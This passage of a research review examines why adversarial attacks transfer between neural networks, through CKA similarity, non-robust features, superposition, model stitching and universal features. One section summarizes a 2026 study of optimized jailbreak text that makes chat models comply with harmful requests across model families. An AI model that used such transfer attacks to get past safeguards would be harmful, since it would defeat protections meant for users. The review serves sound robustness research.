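Klause and Bunzel's most positive result comes from a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. They trained it on 80% of the data to predict transfer rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network, then tested it on the rest. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the true rate. The last column of the table compares the tree's squared error with the error from always predicting the average.

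| Attacks | Accurate predictions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96.1% | 99.0% lower |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 91.4% | 97.9% lower |
| Black-box, untargeted | 73.7% | 95.3% lower |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 71.1% | 94.3% lower |
| All targeted | 8.1% | 1.8% higher |
| All untargeted | 3.6% | 24.8% higher |

Accuracy exceeded 90% in only two subsets, the targeted black-box attacks and the targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks. Over all attacks, the tree did worse than predicting the average. Transfer rates in the two subsets had a standard deviation of only about 3 points, which makes it easier to come within one point but doesn't fully explain the high accuracy. Always predicting the average would have been accurate about 23% of the time for the black-box subset and 17% for the Carlini–Wagner subset.

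The layer counts are a more likely explanation. For these attacks, the transfer rate depended little on the source network, so the target alone was almost enough to predict it. Many of the 20 networks can be identified by their number of layers. Klause and Bunzel split the data at random, so the same targets appeared in both the training and test data. The tree could therefore have memorized a typical rate for each target without using the similarity scores. If the rates are really the share of correct answers after a nearly harmless attack, the tree would mostly have learned how accurate each network is.

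The training data may also have contained near-copies of the test cases. The percentages for the two best subsets match a test set of 152 cases, a fifth of the 760 produced by two attacks on each of 380 ordered pairs of networks. Both attacks on a pair would have the same similarity score and layer counts, and probably similar transfer rates. For most test cases, the tree would have been trained on the other attack on the same pair.

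Klause and Bunzel looked for a pattern that could explain the tree's accuracy but found none. Two simple checks would help: training the tree on the layer counts alone, and testing it on target networks absent from the training data. Without these checks, the result isn't evidence that CKA predicts transfer.

### Choosing test models by CKA

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, published in November 2025 and co-written by Bunzel, builds on that result. Companies can't test a network against attacks from every possible source, so the paper proposes using more than two, with at least one whose CKA to the target is high (above about 0.55) and at least one whose CKA is low (below about 0.35). The risk would then be estimated from the attacks' results by regression. The paper reports no new experiment and cites the earlier study as having shown that CKA works for estimating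 black-box success rates.

The thresholds would be hard to meet because both are two standard deviations from the mean in Klause and Bunzel's data. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only four or five of the 190 pairs would exceed 0.55, and about as many would fall below 0.35. Most of the 20 networks would then lack a partner above 0.55, a partner below 0.35, or both.

Testing with varied sources is still sensible, but measured transfer, as in SAT, would be a more direct way to choose them than CKA.

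### Attacking the most similar layer

SAT and the study by Klause and Bunzel both compare whole networks. Huynh's (2020) master's thesis, *Investigate the Effect of Neural Network Representations on the Transferability*, tested the idea behind mid-layer attacks more directly. If attacks transfer because of shared features, the best source layer to attack should be the one most similar to the target's layers.

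Huynh used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or on CIFAR-10. The number in a CNN's name is its number of layers. The attack moved one layer's activations toward those of a guide image, and Huynh measured how much this raised the target network's error rate. A layer's similarity was the sum of its scores with every layer of the target. Huynh computed these scores with the linear CKA formula, but apparently without subtracting each unit's mean.

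| Data | Source and target | Most similar layer | Best layer to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN-2 to CNN-3 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST | CNN-2 to CNN-5 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST | CNN-3 to CNN-5 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-2 to CNN-3 | 1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-2 to VGG-2 | 2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-2 to VGG-3 | 2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-3 to VGG-2 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-3 to VGG-3 | 3 | 2 |

The most similar layer was the best one to attack in four of the eight cases. Choosing a layer at random would pick the best one in 3.5 cases on average, and always choosing the source's last layer would pick it in six. Huynh describes the results as sometimes consistent with the hypothesis and sometimes not.

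In the last two rows, attacking deeper layers did more damage to the source, raising its error by 12, 21 and then 28 points, but the damage to VGG-2 fell from 13 points to 11 and then 10. So these cases don't fit the alternative explanation either, that attacks transfer best from the layer where they disturb the source most.

The experiment is too small to rule out a relationship. Some of the differences in similarity are tiny, such as 2.682 versus 2.677, and the CIFAR-10 networks were wrong on 40% to 45% of images before any attack. Huynh also suggests that adding up the scores may hide the comparison that matters, because a source layer could closely match one important layer of the target and differ from the rest. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on large networks and compared individual layers.

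### A strong correlation in language models

The most recent direct test, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), took text optimized to make one chat model comply with harmful requests and tried it on others. It compared transfer rates with the models' middle-layer CKA, computed on harmful prompts. The rank correlation was +0.91 for 26 pairs of models from the same family, but −0.34 for pairs from different families, where attacks tended to transfer less between more similar models. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations between different families as low as −0.69.

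Wertheizer and colleagues take the positive correlation between similarity scores and transfer rates as a sign that shared representations let attacks transfer between models. They left out one model, Hermes-2, because attacks from it worked well on its relatives but attacks from its relatives rarely worked on it. Excluding a model because of its transfer rates makes the correlation look stronger than it is. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation was +0.78.

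A larger problem is that some models are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on NeuralChat, a Mistral-family model, worked 60% to 82% of the time whichever model they came from, while attacks on Llama-3 almost never worked. The table gives average transfer rates within and between the two largest families, calculated from the paper's full results, excluding Hermes-2.

| Source | Mistral-family targets | Llama-family targets |
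|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | 49% | 9% |
| Llama family | 43% | 8% |

The transfer rate varies by a factor of about five with the target family but hardly at all with the source family. Yet the Mistral and Llama families represent harmful prompts very differently. On a measure that compares how two models rank the distances between prompts, pairs of Mistral models scored at least 0.80, while Mistral-Llama pairs scored about 0.1.

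These differences between targets could produce much of the positive correlation. CKA is about 1.00 for every pair within the Mistral family and can be as low as 0.92 in the Llama family. The Mistral pairs therefore tend to rank high on both CKA and transfer, because the Mistral models are closely related and easy to attack. If all 15 Mistral pairs ranked above the other 11 on both measures, and CKA were unrelated to transfer within each group, the expected rank correlation would be about 0.73. The observed correlation is higher, at 0.91, so there may be some real relationship between CKA and transfer, but a much weaker one than 0.91 suggests.

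The same explanation accounts for the negative correlation. Llama models are fairly similar to the Qwen and Yi models, but attacks between them rarely work because most of these models are hard to attack from outside. Mistral and Llama models are dissimilar, but attacks from Llama models often work on the vulnerable Mistral models.

A fairer test would subtract each target's average vulnerability, then compare how well similar and dissimilar sources do against the same target. In the table, sources from the target's own family do 6 points better than other sources against Mistral targets and 1 point worse against Llama targets.

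Wertheizer and colleagues also went beyond correlation by training models to have lower CKA with another model on harmful prompts. This training almost eliminated transferred attacks. But it had other components, including one that pushed the model toward refusing, and on Mistral, transfer also fell to zero without the CKA component. The CKA component kept the model from refusing too many harmless requests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reducing similarity stopped the attacks.

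Similarity and transfer might have a common cause even if their correlation survived better controls. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained pairs of models on datasets with controlled amounts of overlap. According to Wertheizer and colleagues, it found that overlap in training data increases both similarity and transfer. Two models that learned from the same examples could then score as similar and fail on the same inputs, even if the attack exploits different features from the ones CKA detects.

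## Why one perturbation can disturb different networks

A perturbation computed on one network might disturb another for at least three reasons. Both networks may have learned the same fragile patterns from their training data. They may store more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap and interfere in similar ways. Or they may process pixels alike because they have similar designs. If transfer depends on shared patterns, a failed transfer suggests that the networks learned different features. If it depends on overlapping features, the networks may have learned the same features but arranged them differently. If it depends on similar designs, even a successful transfer reveals little about what the networks learned.

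### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit patterns that really do help to predict an image's class. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, whether or not a network has a direction for it. With two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

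E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features only for how well they predict the label.

To test whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

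1. Take each training image and choose a wrong class for it.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gives that wrong class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The whole training set looks mislabeled to a person. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

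| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because, if every dog is labeled "horse", a network that learns from the visible dogs will call ordinary dogs horses. It can classify ordinary dogs correctly only by learning the faint patterns that the perturbations added. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the method to five sets of medical images.

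Attacks would then be expected to transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would probably learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture trained this way did on ordinary test images, the more often attacks from the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. However, the test used only one source network and five architectures. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might both learn its patterns more easily and be more vulnerable to its attacks, so similar design could also explain the result.

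Another of their experiments is closer to a mid-layer attack. They altered each starting image so that a standard network's penultimate layer represented it like a guide image, then labeled it with the guide's class. The altered images still looked like the starting images, but in Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on them reached 81.5% accuracy on ordinary images. Springer and colleagues found that such altered images transfer poorly between standard networks. Their features must still be real patterns that another network can learn, even if networks trained on ordinary images often learn other patterns instead.

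### Attacks that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attack can fool one network without transferring well to others. Its attack pushes one network toward a wrong class while keeping ten others, trained from different seeds, on the right one. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it succeeded 98.6% of the time on the source network. On a newly trained network, it produced the chosen class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Networks trained on the relabeled attack images classified only about 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for networks trained on relabeled images from the ordinary attack.

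Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's attack fits their trend, because its examples don't transfer to other networks and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. That seems right, but the experiment also shows that a network has many weaknesses that other networks don't share.

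Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit such weaknesses. They trained four more copies of a ResNet50 from different seeds and recorded how much each successful attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, meaning they hardly affected the other copies.

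| Perturbation limit | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very small perturbations mostly exploit weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones mostly exploit sensitivities that networks share. This could partly explain why Pulfer and colleagues, who used very small perturbations, found so little transfer between foundation models.

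The last column may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization produces good source networks. This training method removes many of the weaknesses specific to one network but doesn't make the shared ones harder to exploit. The average Euclidean distance needed to change the shared features was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

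Crawford and colleagues interpret a large effect on the other copies as a sign that the attack changed patterns in the data. But all the copies have the same architecture, which could instead explain some of the shared sensitivities.

The relabeling experiment faces two further objections. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that perturbations toward a random class also add faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the fixed-label version rules this out, because its robust features point to the wrong class, and that networks trained on it follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. In Nakkiran's replication, which features the networks followed more depended on the attack. With perturbations limited by Euclidean length, networks followed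 the non-robust features more often (33.2% versus 27.3%), but with the 8/255 limit they followed the robust ones more often (40.4% versus 23.7%).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, such as those trained to fill in missing parts of images. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, attacks should transfer poorly between a network trained with labels and one trained without them, even if both learned from the same images.

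### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Springer and colleagues asked whether the non-robust features are statistical accidents of a dataset or small parts of patterns that people also recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In the second case, robust and non-robust features are "entangled", because a picture that contains the larger pattern usually contains its parts.

They trained a network on perturbed images with random wrong labels, so it should have learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from the representations of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance.

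On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored between 21% and 23%. A control network, trained with fixed wrong labels to exclude the leakage that Goh described, scored 11% to 14%. The evidence was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11% and the control scored between 22% and 24%. Some of this may be leftover fragility, since even an adversarially trained network can rely on features that are not very robust. But the control's score on ImageNet hardly changed as the adversarially trained network became more robust, which supports entanglement.

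When features are entangled, an attack can fail to transfer even between networks that have learned parts of the same larger pattern. For example, one standard network might recognize dogs by the texture of the nose and another by the edge of the ear, so an attack on the nose would have little effect on the second network. A more robust source network has to respond to more of the dog, so an attack on it would change several parts at once. This could help explain why attacks made on slightly robust networks transfer well.

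### Many features in few dimensions

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent six features. It can space their directions 60 degrees apart around a circle, numbered in order from 1 to 6. The representation is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₆v₆,

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is a unit vector in its direction. Later layers estimate the strength of feature j as vⱼ · h. If the image contains only feature 1, at strength 1, the estimate for feature 1 is 1. But the estimate for feature 2 is 0.5 and the estimate for feature 3 is −0.5, although neither is present. This is called interference, and it does little harm if few features are present at once.

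An attacker can exploit the interference to make the network confuse feature 1 with feature 3. The smallest perturbation that works raises features 3 and 4 by 0.25 each and lowers features 1 and 6 by 0.25 each. The estimates for features 1 and 3 are then equal, at 0.25, although the image still contains three times as much of feature 1. With six units and perpendicular directions, the attacker would have to lower feature 1 and raise feature 3 by 0.5 each, so that the image contained equal amounts of both.

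Suppose a second network represents the same six features, but features 4 and 6 have swapped places. The same perturbation doesn't bring the estimates for features 1 and 3 any closer together. So an attack can fail to transfer between two networks that have learned the same features, because those features interfere differently. (If all six features vary independently and equally, the linear CKA between these layers is 0.5.) If the second network's arrangement were instead a rotation of the first's, the attack would work just as well, because a rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged.

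Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature occurred, because networks pack in more features when few are present at once. Across 30 networks, vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks placed features in opposite pairs. Making networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so the effect ran in both directions.

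Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of a standard one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last of ResNet18's four main stages, an ordinary image activated about 126 dictionary features on average, compared with about 351 for an image perturbed by an iterative attack.

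These results fit the theory, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in a real network to see whether the network's vulnerability changed.

### From similar data to similar interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, applied the idea to transfer. They trained small networks to compress an input into two dimensions and then decide which of seven classes had the most evidence in it. They varied which classes' evidence tended to occur together, and in each condition compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds.

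| Evidence in the training data | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Independent for every class | 5% |
| Occurs together in pairs of classes | 33% |
| Occurs together for neighbors in a fixed cycle | 98% |

Networks arranged the classes differently from seed to seed when the evidence was independent, but the fixed cycle made nearly all of them learn the same arrangement, apart from rotation. The classes were the same throughout, so the low transfer rate doesn't mean the networks had learned different concepts. In the same kind of task, all 1,000 attacks failed on networks with as many dimensions as classes, so compression caused the vulnerability.

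Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the angles between classes in the output weights to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the two-dimensional layer was only 58.7% accurate. Interference therefore explains attacks much better in heavily compressed networks than in wider ones.

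A narrow layer is not always necessary, though. In networks without one, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The angles between classes were also similar across seeds in all the image experiments, as the explanation of transfer requires.

However, these measurements concern the output layer, where the class directions are known. Arora et al. (2026) make the same point about the evidence from trained networks in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Stevinson and colleagues leave hidden layers mostly to future work, so the theory remains largely untested for mid-layer attacks. They also describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

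The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. When the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust. With harder tasks or smaller networks, the number fell. Less superposition therefore can't be the general reason adversarial training works. Superposition could still cause some vulnerability, since Gorton and Lewis found that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

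*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the first two explanations. Elimadi trained small networks like those of Gorton and Lewis on 30 strong features (standing for robust ones) and 70 weak features (standing for non-robust ones). Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. With fewer features to store, the networks also had less superposition.

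The experiment's design made this outcome likely, though. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, which was several times the largest value a weak feature could have. Elimadi also tested only the range of sparsity in which adversarially trained networks had dropped more features than standard ones. The result shows that the two explanations are compatible, but not that real networks behave this way.

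### Similar designs and shared input processing

Networks might also share sensitivities because of how they are built. Two convolutional networks, for instance, apply small filters across the whole image, so a perturbation that disrupts this processing could disturb both, even if they had learned quite different concepts.

Hwang and colleagues found that transfer depends strongly on architecture, which fits this idea. *Defense That Attacks* instead attributes the strong transfer between closely related standard networks to highly similar learned features. Its experiment can't separate the two explanations, because those networks had similar designs and learned the same task.

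*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that attacks computed on neural networks also transfer to classifiers with hand-designed features. These classifiers can't share learned features with the source network, but they may still respond to the same edges and textures. The result therefore supports shared input processing as the explanation more than shared architecture.

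Network design can't be the whole explanation, because the training data also affects robustness. Engstrom and colleagues point to an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain only what an adversarially trained network represents. Training on these images produced a more robust classifier, even with an ordinary architecture and training method. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images raised accuracy under attack at 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so changing the data removed only part of the vulnerability.

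Training can also make networks with different designs sensitive to the same perturbations. When Wang and colleagues transferred attacks between adversarially trained classifiers, a simple iterative attack did about as well as the strongest specialized transfer attack in their comparison. They attribute the transfer to the networks' shared sensitivity rather than to a sophisticated attack.

### Which results would separate the explanations?

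The three explanations make different predictions about how well mid-layer attacks should transfer when one thing changes and the rest stay the same.

| Explanation | New random seed | New architecture | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns | High transfer | High if the new design learns the same patterns | High only if the same patterns still predict the labels |
| Superposition | High only if the data lead to one arrangement of features | Lower if the new design arranges features differently | High if the same features tend to occur together |
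| Similar design | High transfer | Falls as the designs diverge | Little change |

The strongest evidence against the first explanation would be an attack that transfers well but produces images from which a new network learns nothing when they are relabeled. None of the relabeling experiments above found one. Nakka and Salzmann's transfer from an X-ray classifier to ImageNet classifiers is harder for the first explanation to account for, because patterns that reveal a lung disease are unlikely to predict the breed of a dog. Unless the X-ray network inherited features from ImageNet, generic textures or shared input processing would explain that result better.

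The key evidence against the superposition explanation would be two networks whose features interfere in nearly the same way but whose attacks don't transfer. High transfer between networks with very different interference would also count against it. Testing this in hidden layers would require identifying the same features in both networks, for example with sparse autoencoders, and then checking whether the angles between those features are similar in the two networks.

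Some results suggest that similar design doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues' small networks all had the same design, yet transfer between them ranged from 5% to 98% depending on the data. Similar filters also can't explain why Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks moved a target network's hidden layers toward one particular class, because both networks had to learn that class.

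The relabeling experiments most directly support the first explanation in real image networks, while the best evidence that interference controls transfer comes from small artificial networks. Both explanations may be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that relabeled attacks teach a new network about ordinary images because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features.

No study from 2026 appears to test all three explanations together. Such a study could train networks with several designs and seeds on datasets that contain the same features but differ in which ones occur together. If a mid-layer attack transferred well only between networks trained with the same combinations, that would favor the superposition explanation. If it transferred equally well across all the datasets, relabeling the perturbed images and training a new network on them would help distinguish fragile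 patterns from similar design.

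## How far interpretability research supports universal features

Interpretability researchers have looked for universal features by comparing the hidden layers of separately trained networks. These networks often represent the same ordinary images as similar to each other, and a linear map is often enough to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The evidence is much weaker for the version of the universality hypothesis in which individual features match one to one. Nearly all of this work uses ordinary inputs, so it can miss differences that a transferred attack would reveal.

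### Four versions of the claim

In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* whether networks trained from different random weights learn the same representations. They first looked for matching units, and found that some had clear counterparts in the other networks and some had none. But groups of units could span the same subspace even when the individual units differed. In 2020, Olah and colleagues restated the claim in terms of features. A feature need not be a single neuron, so two networks can share a curve detector even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

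The hypothesis therefore has at least four versions:

| Version | What may still differ | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | The order of the units | Correlate individual units |
| Same features | The direction that represents each feature | Pair up features one to one |
| Same subspaces | How each network divides a subspace into features | Fit a linear map |
| Same relations between inputs | Everything except which inputs are alike | CKA, nearest-neighbor overlap |

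For example, suppose one network has one feature for fur and one for snouts. A second network has one feature that adds fur and snouts and one that subtracts snouts from fur. A linear map converts either pair into the other, so the networks share a subspace, but neither of the second network's features represents fur alone.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that assessing a claim of convergence requires knowing what it compares and which differences it allows. The result of the comparison also depends on the inputs used.

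### Connecting two networks with a stitching layer

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network, A, to the later layers of another, B. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and the researcher trains only a simple layer s between them. For an input x, the stitched network computes

B_{>l}(s(A_{≤l}(x))),

where A_{≤l} stands for A's layers up to layer l and B_{>l} for B's layers after it. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus B's own error.

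*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) used stitching to choose between two views of training. In the "snowflakes" view, every network learns its own incompatible representations. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. For convolutional networks, the stitching layer applied the same linear map at every position in the image, so it could recombine features but not move them to other positions.

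The results favored the second picture. Stitching together two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer was used. Early layers trained on ImageNet without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels while raising the error by at most about 5 points. CKA was inconsistent across these comparisons and could be as low as 0 for networks that differed only in their seeds.

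Bansal and colleagues also stitched the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which shows that the stitching layer was too simple to learn the task by itself. When they instead retrained all the later layers of the trained network, the combined network could perform equally well whether its early layers were trained or untrained.

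Better networks were also compatible with worse ones. Replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 made it more accurate. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well as the first half of a standard CIFAR-10 network.

These results are good evidence for shared subspaces but weaker evidence for shared features, because the stitching layer can discard anything B doesn't use. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but the stitching layer can ignore them. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage, which is fair if the aim is to judge how useful a representation is. But it also means that stitching can succeed even if A has many features with no counterpart in B.

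### Stitching robust and standard networks

A low penalty on ordinary images is also weak evidence of how the stitched network reacts to perturbed ones. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, then tested the stitched networks on ordinary images and under AutoAttack.

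Every combination of networks kept its accuracy on ordinary images, wherever they were stitched together. A standard front network with a robust end network lost its accuracy under attack when the stitch came after the first few layers, but a robust front with a standard end kept it only when the stitch was near the output.

These results don't necessarily mean that the robust and standard networks had different features. Balogh and Jelasity also stitched robust networks to themselves, where a layer that did nothing would have preserved the network's behavior. Training on ordinary images produced a different layer, which raised accuracy on those images at almost every position but made the network considerably less robust. So a stitching layer can perform very well on ordinary images and still change how a network reacts to perturbations, even when the features on both sides are identical.

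For a fairer test, Balogh and Jelasity also trained the stitching layer on perturbed images. Two robust networks then fitted together at every layer and kept both kinds of accuracy. Robust and standard networks generally still didn't fit together. In some of these cases, when the stitching layer trained only on perturbed images, the stitched network assigned most images to a single class, which gives 10% accuracy under any attack. A failed stitch can also mean that the training failed, as they acknowledge. But the same procedure worked for pairs of robust networks, so a real difference in sensitivity is more likely.

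Successful stitches near the output are hardly evidence of shared features. In the last layers, each network has grouped the images into ten clusters, one for each class, and a linear map can easily match ten clusters to ten others. Balogh and Jelasity checked this with a network trained to read digits in photographs of house numbers. Its last layers could replace those of a CIFAR-10 network with little loss of accuracy, although the two datasets have no classes in common. Stitches in the middle layers are more informative, and robust and standard networks failed to match there.

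### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct test of whether two networks learn the same features. One could train an autoencoder on each network and count the matching dictionary entries. But even two autoencoders trained on the same network learn different dictionaries, so a mismatch between networks does not necessarily mean their features differ.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. In a small language model, Pythia 160M, the features fell into two groups, those with close counterparts and "orphans" matched to largely unrelated features. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, only 30% of the features had a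 close counterpart. The share was usually higher for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

Comparisons between networks are hard to interpret because retraining an autoencoder on the same network can produce different features. If 30% of features matched between two language models, that could be as much agreement as the method finds between two runs on the same model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures how often a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained, and its title distinguishes the unstable features from the subspaces, which are reproducible. Much of the instability may come from the autoencoder, which can divide the same subspace into features in more than one way.

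Another approach is to train a single autoencoder on several networks, so that one set of features describes them all. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for vision networks with different designs. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does it for language models, after converting each model's activations to a shared space. Its autoencoder learned 32,768 features from 400,000 activation vectors, drawn equally from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, and used 32 features to describe each vector. It left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained in these four models and 11% in a fifth, OLMo, which it had not been trained on.

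The OLMo result is encouraging, because a dictionary that only combined separate sets of features for four models should have done worse on a new model. But the conversion to a shared space makes the models look more alike before the autoencoder processes their activations. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a given feature means the same thing in every model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* takes its examples from features with high overlap between models and states that these examples are not a random sample.

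The problem Jones illustrated with cat ears and cat tails also affects shared dictionaries. A joint autoencoder could describe one network's ear feature and another's tail feature as a single "cat" feature, and the photographs that most activate it would look the same for both networks.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

The largest direct search covers 162 vision models, all but one of them trained. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. They worked with the layer just before the output and avoided the problem of different coordinates by describing each model through the similarities between its representations of the images:

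1. For each model, compute a table S of the similarity between every pair of images.
2. Find a table W with no negative entries, with a row for each image and 50 columns, such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every image a weight, such as a high weight for food.
3. For each pair of models, match their dimensions one to one.
4. Compute the squared cosine similarity of each matched pair, correct it for chance, and average over all the other models.

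This gives each dimension a universality score, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means the dimension reappears exactly in every model. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the procedure on the same model typically gave 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only about 64% of the practical maximum.

Universal dimensions were usually meaningful to people. Raters looked at the 64 images with the highest weights for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common property in 78% of cases among the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% among the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images by a concept, either alone or together with a visual property such as color.

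However, universal dimensions were no more important to a model than its others. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones explained the model's similarities. The correlation between this drop and the dimension's universality was 0.01. Each model therefore combines some widely shared concepts with much structure of its own.

Recurrence alone doesn't show that training produced the shared structure, so Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with random noise, the pixels themselves, and untrained versions of 79 architectures as controls.

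| Dimensions from | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| The 162 models | One another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | The 162 models | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |
| Pixels | The 162 models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | The 162 models | 0.030 |

Untrained networks agreed with one another about as much as trained ones did. The small difference between the two averages means little because they come from different sets of networks. The dimensions that untrained networks shared were mostly different from those that trained networks share, so training replaces one kind of common structure with another.

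Mahner and colleagues also used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Among the 162 models, those with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.06 among untrained networks. The correlations were much closer for human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out, at 0.76 and 0.67. Some of what people and models have in common may therefore come from the images and network design rather than from learning.

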